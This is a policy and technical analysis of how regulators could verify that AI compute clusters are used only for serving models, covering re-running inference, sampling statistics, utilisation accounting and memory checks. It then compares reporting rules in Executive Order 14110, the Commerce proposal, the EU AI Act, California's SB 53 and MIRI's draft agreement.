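Re-running would be simple if the same model and prompt always produced the same numbers. They often don't, because chips round the result of each addition, and the order of the additions then affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time
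- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up

A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Batch size changes constantly as users come and go. Different splits can give slightly different totals. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

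Other causes are easier to control. Serving software often picks tokens partly at random, but the operator can record the seed that determines the choices. In some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch affect which experts a token reaches, so Baker and colleagues suggest re-running whole batches.

A verifier that cannot reproduce the calculation exactly has to accept near matches, with a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences that arise without cheating. That tolerance may have to be large. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that major updates to one software library changed a model's intermediate results by 1 to 5%. An operator could hide modified software, or some extra work, within a tolerance of that size. Statistical tests can limit how much it hides but cannot reduce the amount to zero.

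The same experiments suggest that a verifier can often require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when Cankaya kept the same chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model across chips. The exceptions were some models compressed to integers, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of these conditions, only batch size normally changes during serving, so the operator would need to log one extra number per forward pass.

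Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of a GPU's forward pass through Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. A verifier could therefore check the work without owning the same chips, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using one. The operator could instead install software whose results don't depend on batch size. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead for its V4 models.

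### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false and 300 are checked, the chance that at least one false record is among those checked is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table gives Cankaya's results for other sample sizes.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
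|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the size of the cluster, so three hundred checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Re-running can therefore take a very small part of the cluster's capacity.

The formula holds only if every check of a false record detects it. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Checks can also fail honest records. If one honest record in 1,000 fails because of a technical fault, 26% of honest operators will have at least one failure in a sample of 300. A verifier that treated every failure as cheating would falsely accuse these operators and soon wreck the agreement.

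Some jobs are far larger than others, so 1% of the records can represent much more than 1% of the chip-hours. The verifier should therefore select each job with probability proportional to its declared chip-hours. A sample of the records cannot reveal work that the operator left out of them, so the verifier also has to compare the records with the taps and the chip count.

### Whether the declared work fills the chips

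Even a true record may overstate the time a job needed. In one approach that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates that time from the amount of arithmetic:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The model with 100 billion active parameters from the background section needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations in an hour. At 10% utilisation, it would process about 1.8 million tokens in that time, so a verified record of that many tokens would account for one chip-hour. If the operator could reach 20%, the same tokens would take only half an hour, and the chip would be free for the other half.

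This uncertainty is especially large for serving. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and text generation leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To be safe, a verifier should assume the highest utilisation the operator could plausibly achieve. But an honest operator may run its chips below that level to give users quick answers, and could not then account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator become more efficient, though the operator would still need spare capacity.

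Physical measurements can narrow the estimate. The verifier might check that each chip's power draw matches a pattern recorded during the declared work, as the monitor from Kimpson and colleagues does. Total energy use is less informative. The lowest limit on hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues reached was 5.9% of capacity, which would still allow about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations a year on 100,000 H100s.

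### What an unexplained 5% amounts to

Suppose the accounting leaves 5% of the chip-hours unexplained on a cluster of 100,000 H100s over a year. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

- 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.05 = 43.8 million chip-hours
- 43.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is as much as 5,000 H100s could do in a full year of training. It is about 19 times the compute of Beam's pre-training and an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. With 8-bit arithmetic, the total could approach 1.2 × 10²⁶.

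The acceptable unexplained share therefore depends on the rule. To exclude a 10²⁶ FLOP run within the year, the verifier must get that share below 8% for 16-bit training, or 4% for 8-bit. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the limits are 0.8% and 0.4%. The limits are lower for larger clusters, because 5% of a million chips is ten times as much compute as 5% of 100,000.

How the unexplained chip-hours are distributed also matters. A few scattered minutes on every chip would be hard to use for a large training run, but 5,000 chips with no records could train continuously.

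Some gaps have innocent causes, such as repairs and low demand. By DeepSeek's figures, serving left 18% of node-hours for other work, far more than any of these limits allows. An operator with a gap that large would have to declare the other work or switch off the idle chips, and a power meter can confirm that the chips are off.

### What is in memory

Conventional training takes about 16 times as much memory as serving the same model at one byte per parameter, so the verifier can also check what a server's memory holds. It asks the server for randomly chosen pieces of the declared weights and times the reply. Reading a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds, according to Cankaya. To show that the memory holds nothing else, the verifier fills the free space with random data and then asks for pieces of that.

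A cluster can't pass this second test while it is serving a model, because the KV cache occupies much of the spare memory and changes with every token. The test is more useful as an occasional wipe, after which the operator reloads only the declared model. Repeated wipes would erase any partly trained weights and optimizer state that the operator had not moved elsewhere.

Wiping interrupts service. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of chips takes tens of minutes for its working memory and hours for its solid-state disks. Amodo's first test on a rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. He treats memory checks as an optional addition to taps.

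### What has been built

The parts are at very different stages of development, and nobody has yet tested them as a complete system. Scher and Thiergart made the table's time estimates in November 2024.

| Part | Existing work | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and registry | Ordinary inspection and record-keeping | Under 1 year |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt exchange, but no tested treaty version | No estimate |
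| Re-running declared work | Cankaya's exact reproduction of a 4-billion-parameter model | 1–5 years |
| Memory wiping | Amodo's first test on one rack | No estimate |
| Secure processors beside or inside AI chips | Designs and early development | 2–5 years |

Cankaya sets a design requirement that operators be able to install the system within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. The stock exchange taps show that the basic equipment works at commercial scale, but an exchange is not trying to deceive whoever reads its records. Researchers at Rice University have built a network switch that removes hidden signals from traffic. A treaty would probably need a simpler version with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody has made.

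Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the technical methods as a group. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect operators to be able to get around the methods until researchers make substantial progress.

### Secrecy and the choice of computers

To re-run a job, someone has to load the operator's weights and code, and its users' prompts, onto a computer that the verifier trusts. Scher and Thiergart consider this access a major drawback, and think that in some futures a government might guard such information as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. They would re-run the jobs in a datacentre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

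Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree to trust the same advanced chip. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The alternative is to install at least three small clusters in the operator's building, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same data, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

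This arrangement keeps the weights on site, but the verifier's machine still handles them. Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter, and that a machine could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would need to set a limit on failures. A few thousand leaked bits would reveal almost nothing of a large model's weights, but might be enough to describe a valuable training technique.

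A zero-knowledge proof would avoid showing the verifier's machine any weights, because it proves cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data used in it. One such system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is very slow, but it is less of an obstacle if only a sample of requests is proved. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for such a model. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. However, these proofs use integer arithmetic and don't reproduce a GPU's rounding, so the verifier would again have to accept near matches.

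Users' privacy is a separate problem, because some AI companies promise customers not to keep their prompts at all. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after a few days or letting large customers store their own. They estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference.

### Whether the chips should keep the records

A verifier could rely on security features built into the chips instead of watching them from outside. Each chip would run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate for each job stating the model and data used. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the records would come from inside the chip rather than being inferred from network traffic or power use.

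They object that current chips are not secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), such as the secure processor beside each AI chip described in the background section, are a compromise. Besides restricting the chip's connections, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the operator's registry, and the parties could update the processor's rules later. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested within two years and then fitted to existing chips. Both sides would still have to trust the processor, and Cankaya advises researchers to stop pursuing this kind of shared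 trust.

*Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about chip-level evidence for domestic regulation. It rates a system that proves which model produced an answer as "near-term", and estimates that companies could comply with a requirement for one within two or three years. Cloud providers already have the underlying technology, but Google's and Amazon's model services did not offer it to users, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service. The two assessments are compatible because a regulator can often trust the chip's manufacturer, while a rival state may suspect the manufacturer of helping the operator. Proof of where an answer came from would also not show how the chip spent its remaining hours, unless the chip had to certify every job.

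### Sites outside the account

Accounting covers only the chips the verifier knows about. Even if the declared cluster's records were perfect, an undeclared site with 5,000 H100s could do as much training in a year as the unexplained 5% of the example cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes undeclared sites from its scope. Baker and colleagues treat them as a separate problem that a verifier must also solve, because an operator intent on cheating would choose the least guarded route.

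Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden buildings. Satellite images can show a datacentre under construction but are unlikely to show whether it will contain AI chips. Chip production is easier to monitor because it is concentrated in a few companies, although inspectors would still have to trace the chips already sold.

People can also provide evidence, and this requires little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and a hidden site would also need builders, suppliers and technicians. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and the verifier, so that meeting the verifier would not identify someone as a whistleblower. They acknowledge that a state could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and that AI may reduce how many engineers it needs.

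An assessor judging a claim about one cluster can mostly ignore undeclared sites. These sites matter when the claim covers a whole company or country, or when one of them could be used to train on rollouts from the declared cluster.

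## Writing a reporting rule for machines that can change use

To check an operator's claim that a cluster only serves models, a regulator must first know that the cluster exists and who runs it. Reporting rules provide this information by requiring operators to describe their machines or their work. The rule's drafters must choose what triggers this requirement: how much computing capacity an operator has installed, how it says it will use that capacity, or how much compute a particular training run uses.

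A reporting duty based on installed capacity still applies when the hardware changes use. An operator that moves chips from inference to training has as many chips as before, so the regulator does not need to know how they are used. But the duty also covers operators that will never train a model.

A duty based on declared use spares those operators, but a declaration can become false in less than an hour. An operator may declare in January, in good faith, that a cluster only serves users, then decide in March to train on it. Unless the rule also requires operators to report changes, the regulator will still be relying on the January declaration.

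A reporting duty based on a training run attaches to the model, not the hardware, so it still applies when the developer moves work between clusters, provided the developer adds up the compute from all of them. The regulator may learn of the run late and may never learn which machines were used. Whether a run must be reported can also depend on whether inference done during the run counts as training compute. In Beam's main reinforcement learning run, 82% of the GPUs did only inference.

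### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used all three approaches. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Renting the same machines for inference would not have triggered a report, so cloud companies would have needed a way to distinguish training from inference.

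The third duty concerned hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until Commerce set other conditions, a cluster qualified if it met all of these:

- its machines were in a single datacentre
- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", so that each could reach the others through a chain of such links
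- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI"

The order did not name a number format, and the format changes the threshold by a factor of two:

- at 16 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s
- at 8 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 H100s

A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore falls just short of the threshold at 16 bits but reaches almost twice it at 8 bits. Reaching the threshold takes about 556 of Nvidia's GB200 racks at 16 bits but only 139 at 4 bits.

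The cluster threshold fits the model threshold well, because a cluster that barely qualified could train a reportable model in about a month at 40% utilisation.

### Whether a serving cluster could have escaped

The words "for training AI" are most naturally read as describing the kind of capacity to measure, since they follow "theoretical maximum computing capacity", and a maximum does not depend on what the machines are doing. But operators of serving clusters could have argued that the words limited the reporting duty to machines meant for training.

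Commerce's explanation of its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) supports the second reading. The department wanted to know how many companies develop advanced models, plan to, or "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" them. On that reading, a serving cluster of general-purpose GPUs would have counted. Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s, would have had nearly three times the threshold capacity, even if Anthropic used it entirely for inference.

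The operator of a cluster whose chips have their weights fixed in silicon would have had a good case for exclusion, because the cluster cannot be used for training. The case would have been weaker for chips such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, on which training is unsupported but perhaps possible.

The other conditions were more likely to exempt serving clusters. Under the order, two neighbouring datacentres with 60,000 H100s each would have fallen below the threshold at 16 bits. The proposed rule dropped the single-datacentre condition but raised the network condition to more than 300 gigabits per second. The order would have covered a large cluster with 200-gigabit links, but the proposal would not, although Google has trained across regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A drafter would do better to make operators report their network speed than to exempt clusters with slower networks.

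Commerce removed one ambiguity by specifying performance "without sparsity", which excludes the doubled figures on some data sheets, but it did not name a number format.

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a later order from July 2025, is a clearer model for the wording. It defines a data centre project as one with more than 100 megawatts of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". The order speeds up permits and doesn't require reporting, but because it lists the uses together, an operator gains nothing by choosing one label over another.

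### What the quarterly notices would have contained

The proposed rule would have required companies to email Commerce every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired, developed or come into possession of a large cluster, and to list any such activity planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

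This timetable works better for reporting the purchase of a cluster than a change in its use. Suppose a company files its notice on 15 April and decides the next day to train on 101,000 H100s that have been serving users. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations by mid-May, two months before the next notice is due on 15 July.

A switch to smaller training runs would not have been a reportable activity, because the company would have acquired no new machines. Commerce had to ask about training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and safety tests. It could have added other questions, but the proposal did not require operators to report how much of a cluster's time went to serving, training or producing rollouts. The government would have had a good list of large clusters but little information about how they were used.

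Commerce never got to test the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as unfinished as of November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. A later administration could therefore revive capacity reporting without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

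### Thresholds based on the model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says the developer may have to do this before training ends if it can foresee that the model will pass the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

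No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and most estimates include only the final pre-training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a much broader count, under which developers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for data they discarded.

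Suppose a developer pre-trains the background section's model, which has 100 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. A quarter of those tokens are synthetic, selected from 25 trillion that an equally large model generated. Training still takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the data adds 2 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹³ = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. Machines that ran only inference contributed 45% of it. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the developer could exclude the compute used to generate it, and the total would fall to 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows this because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

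The counting rules do not mention rollouts. But a rollout is private, model-generated training data, so the same principle should apply, even when the model learns nothing from the rollout. Developers need not count evaluations, the training of reward models, or research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. They can also leave out the compute used to train a larger model that they distil into a smaller one.

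The Commission accepts estimates based on the number of chips and hours of use, or on the 6N rule. It counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, and allows an error of 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Companies that improve someone else's model face a different test. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modification counts if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company could run a substantial reinforcement learning project on a strong model and stay below that threshold.

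California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The act does not specify how to treat synthetic data. Developers must publish information about a covered model when they release it and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

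### The rules compared

The EU and California laws impose duties on developers of models. Neither requires a company to report a cluster merely because it is large.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Threshold | Includes serving clusters? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Having a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Yes, if the chips can train | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule | Acquiring a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Yes, if the chips can train | Not final when the order ended |
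| EU AI Act | Training a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model | 10²⁶ operations | No | In effect since January 2026 |

The US export rule of November 2026 covers rented clusters, but it concerns access by Chinese companies and is not a general duty to report. The EU threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, so a developer close to the limit should check for an amendment.

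Whether a new bill covers a serving cluster depends on what event triggers the reporting duty. If the event is a training run, the cluster is outside the bill until someone trains on it. If it is owning, renting or building machines, the cluster may be covered from the day it opens. The definition of "training" also matters, because it determines whether a site that only generates rollouts contributes to a reportable run.

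### A much lower threshold: the MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a far stricter rule based on capacity. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². To enforce these limits, governments would move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. At 16-bit precision, that cutoff is about 1/6,300 of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A single GB200 rack would exceed it, as would three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building.

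The number 16 comes from the training limits. At 8 bits and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered group could therefore complete a small run but would struggle with a banned one. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Each country would give the coalition a register of the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of its chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval. The draft makes no exception for chips used for inference. Groups of chips above the limit would need monitoring if their owners could configure them either to train AI or to run it.

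Article VII, which covers chip use, would let operators keep serving existing models, but only with continuous on-site checks. The coalition could use inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, declarations of workloads, and re-runs of declared work. It could also limit the speed of the chips or of the links between them. The article deals with fungibility by putting the consequences of doubt on the operator, who would have to switch the chips off if the coalition still could not confirm that a cluster was free of prohibited training.

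In 2026 MIRI expanded its definition to cover any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition left it feasible to train a model across many small groups of chips, each below the original limit. The draft already banned such networks, but inspectors who found one group might not have been able to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

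The change matters most for chips with a lot of memory and little arithmetic speed, a combination common in hardware sold for inference. Under the original limit, an owner could have kept 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips unregistered. Together they have about 10.2 terabytes of memory, almost enough to train a 671-billion-parameter model by conventional methods. The memory limit reduces the number of unregistered chips allowed to 13.

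MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many groups of chips, making the run easier to discover. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs. But a drafter can adopt the limit without accepting the exact numbers, since memory is as easy to read from a data sheet as speed.

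Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They also warn that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI development substantially through inference. Developers have since given research agents a larger role in building new models, which weakens the case for monitoring inference only to check that it isn't training.

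### What a useful report would contain

A domestic rule can borrow the idea of a register without the on-site inspectors. For a large cluster that can change use, a regulator would want a report with the following contents:

- The number of chips of each type, their total memory, and their peak speed at 16 and 8 bits without sparsity. Stating both speeds avoids the factor-of-two ambiguity in the 2023 order.
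- The speed of the links inside each group of chips, between groups, and to other sites.
- The names of the owner, the tenant and the company that schedules jobs, with the date on which each agreement can end. The owner should report the hardware and whoever schedules the jobs should report its use. For Colossus 1, that might mean one filing from SpaceX and another from Anthropic.
- Chip-hours in the past quarter, divided by purpose, with rollouts and synthetic data separate from serving.
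- The destination of any outputs used for training, including the model and the developer if the operator knows them.
- The same division of chip-hours for the whole company, to show any training moved to other sites.
- Planned changes in use, control or capacity.

The US proposal did not include the chip-hours. The table shows an invented quarterly return for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which has 218.4 million chip-hours in 91 days.

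| Purpose | Share | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 60% | 131.0 million |
| Rollouts and synthetic data for training | 15% | 32.8 million |
| Evaluation and other internal inference | 8% | 17.5 million |
| Training | 10% | 21.8 million |
| Idle or under repair | 7% | 15.3 million |

The operator could fairly describe this cluster as "primarily" for serving. But at 40% utilisation, its training hours provide 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per quarter, which is three times the EU threshold if it all goes into one model. At that pace, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take just over three quarters. The report should therefore carry forward a running total for each large run, because one quarter's figures alone would not reveal that the run had passed 10²⁶.

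If a rule required 14 days' notice of every switch between inference and training, an operator could not move nodes to training at night, as DeepSeek did. A better rule would let the operator declare a ceiling on its training hours and change use freely below it. The ceiling must be based on the size of the training run that concerns the regulator. On the example cluster, a ceiling of 25% would permit 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a quarter. Keeping training below 10²⁵ FLOP would require a ceiling of about 3%.

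Operators would give notice before exceeding the ceiling or starting a run expected to pass a stated size. Cloud companies could support this with automatic warnings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, a warning at a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP would come after about 18 million H100-hours.

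### Burden, secrecy and false alarms

The burden would be small for the largest operators. Commerce estimated that complying with its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all affected companies, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a sixth of one full-time job. Cloud companies already keep many of the necessary records for billing, and Ansari rates monitoring based on those records as deployable now.

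Dividing the hours by purpose would take more work, because billing records do not show why a customer ran a job. An operator would have to ask its users to label their jobs, as Alibaba does, and some labels would be wrong. The regulator would also rely on the operator's own figures. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US rules included an independent technical way to check reported compute, so the operator's report is a starting point for the checks in the previous section and cannot replace them.

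Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A competitor who saw a sudden rise in training hours could infer that a new model is coming, and could learn something about how the developer trains from the share spent on rollouts. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and planned to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which generally forbids publication. A central file on the country's largest clusters would still attract spies, so the regulator should collect only what it will use.

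Rounding the figures would protect some secrets but make the reports less precise. If operators rounded each share to the nearest 5 percentage points, the training figure for the example cluster could be wrong by up to 2.5 points, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter. That error is tolerable if the rule is meant to detect runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would make the figure useless for detecting runs of 10²⁵.

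False alarms are less of a problem for capacity reports than for telemetry, because owning 100,000 chips doesn't suggest that a company has done anything wrong. They arise when the regulator compares reports with other evidence, since mislabelled jobs, repairs and differences in utilisation will produce mismatches. If 15 companies file four reports a year and 5% contain an innocent mismatch, the regulator will have three a year to look into, which it can do by asking the company. It should do this before penalising anyone, and fine companies only for late, missing or knowingly false reports.

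### The case for leaving inference capacity unreported

Some of the best arguments against reporting inference capacity are also arguments for thresholds on training. The Institute for Law & AI favours training compute as a first filter because it tracks a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it in advance, and it spares small companies and researchers. A company that only runs another developer's model contributes little to the risks the filter is meant to catch. Regulators who want to know about new frontier models can ask the few developers that train them, who know far more about those models than a data centre's owner does.

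Capacity thresholds also catch more operators each year. By the end of 2025, buyers had bought enough GB200 racks to build about 48 clusters at the 2023 threshold, measured at 16 bits. Without regular updates, a rule written for a handful of companies could soon cover many that only serve users. During the US consultation, Omaar (2024) also criticised the use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

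These arguments are persuasive if the regulator trusts developers to report their own training runs. They are weaker if it wants an independent way to detect unreported runs, because those runs may use exempt machines. An exemption for inference also requires someone to decide which clusters qualify, and proving that a cluster of general-purpose GPUs only serves users takes far more effort than reporting its size.

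A short form for operators that serve models would meet most of the objections. They would report their chips, the network, the parties in control and a ceiling on training hours, but not a detailed breakdown of chip-hours. An operator would file the full report once it exceeded the ceiling or began supplying rollouts or synthetic data for a large training run. Operators of fixed-weight chips could be exempt from reporting, unless the chips can store added weights or share a site with many other AI chips.
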